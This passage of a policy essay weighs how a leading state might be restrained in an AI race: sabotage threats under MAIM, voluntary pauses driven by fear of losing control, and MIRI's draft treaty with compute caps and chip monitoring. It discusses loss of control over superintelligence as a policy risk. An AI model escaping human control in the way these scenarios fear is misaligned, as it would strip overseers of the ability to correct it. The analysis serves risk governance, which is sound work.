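The wider relationship also limits what the talks can achieve. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the détente. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins". The Chinese economist Cui Fan told the newspaper that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If he is right, the talks may make accidents less dangerous but are unlikely to restrain the country in the lead.

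### Would the leader stop itself?

A leader that feared losing control of its own system might hold back without any threat from outside. To see how much fear it would take, suppose a dash is worth 20 to the leader if it keeps control and costs 80 if it doesn't. If *r* is the risk of losing control, the value of an undisturbed dash is

(1 − *r*) × 20 − *r* × 80 = 20 − 100 × *r*

At a risk of 10%, this comes to 10, the value in the table above. At 15% it falls to 5, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the leader drops from 0.67 to 0.5. At 20% the dash is worth nothing, so the leader has no reason to attempt it and a pledge removes no check. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could therefore reduce or even eliminate the need for the threat of sabotage.

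The calculation assumes that waiting avoids the danger, which it may not if the follower would soon take the same gamble.

The people building AI seem to reason like this already. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, collects their statements. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Both companies have kept developing more capable systems. Some of these statements may be salesmanship, but they are still evidence that sincere worry and competition can coexist for years.

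Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and has since become chief AI officer at Meta, now has the same worry. He wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. According to VOA, he called on researchers to leave the "default path". A member of Congress who shared his essay wanted lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, meanwhile, was promising to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

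A developer could pause without waiting for Congress, and it might time the pause well, because its engineers would probably be the first to see a system behaving dangerously. But its competitors could carry on, and the developer could restart whenever it liked. MIRI estimated in its November 2025 draft treaty that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single American company that paused would probably have even less time before a domestic rival overtook it.

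A foreign government would also struggle to tell whether a pause was real, because the company could keep using an unreleased model for research. Beijing might not even see the decision as the company's own. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

Fear and voluntary pauses have a deeper weakness as substitutes for the threat of sabotage, because they restrain only a leader that doubts it can control its system. A leader confident of control has no such reason to stop, yet a follower worried about domination has most reason to fear that leader's success.

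### Limits that rivals can check

Verified limits on AI development could restrain a confident leader too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares such limits with three other ways in which governments might handle advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
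- **US National Project:** The American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies carry on much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** AI develops slowly because states threaten to disrupt one another's projects, as in MAIM.

They rate each on four dangers. "Bad lock-in" means that a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

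| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by two researchers who openly favour a halt, not measurements, but they show how much depends on what replaces the threat of sabotage. Only a move to a halt lowers both the risk of war and the risk of losing control. If states renounced sabotage and went back to a light touch, the risk of war would fall from high to medium, but the risk of losing control would rise from medium to high. If the leader answered the pledge with a national project, the risk of losing control would rise and the risk of war would stay the same.

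Barnett and Scher leave open how states would move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. They ask whether mechanisms for "credible non-aggression" or for sharing the benefits of AI could make that possible. A pledge might therefore be more useful as part of such an agreement than as a step taken before it.

MIRI's draft treaty shows what the agreement might contain. It measures training runs in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The cap is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The limits are meant to stop development well short of AI that can automate AI research, so a leader that complied could not begin an intelligence recursion.

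The plan relies on chips being expensive, specialised and needed in the thousands. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones as factories made them, and monitor how they were used. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose forbidden research.

The treaty's outline is harsher on violators. Its measures begin with export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans, and end with "Disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). David Abecassis, who doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project, co-wrote the treaty. So even a plan that replaces national threats with a worldwide agreement keeps some form of disruption as an option, and a state that had renounced sabotage unconditionally could not take part in that disruption. A pledge with an exception for proven violators would avoid this conflict.

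Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most and initially the only members of the council that governs the agreement. Together they could put enormous pressure on a third country. If one of them cheated, the council would probably be deadlocked, and the other would have to act alone. It could restart its own programme, which in Gan's model is often enough to make cheating unattractive, or turn to sabotage after all.

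Verified limits come closest, of the restraints considered here, to replacing the threat of sabotage, because they don't depend on the leader's doubts or good intentions. But they could arrive too late. According to the treaty proposal, its plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but new methods of development could weaken it, and the political will to adopt it did not exist. A year later, the two governments still had not said what their joint guardrails would cover. Until inspectors can count the chips, a follower that gives up sabotage has to rely mainly on the leader's fear of its own technology.
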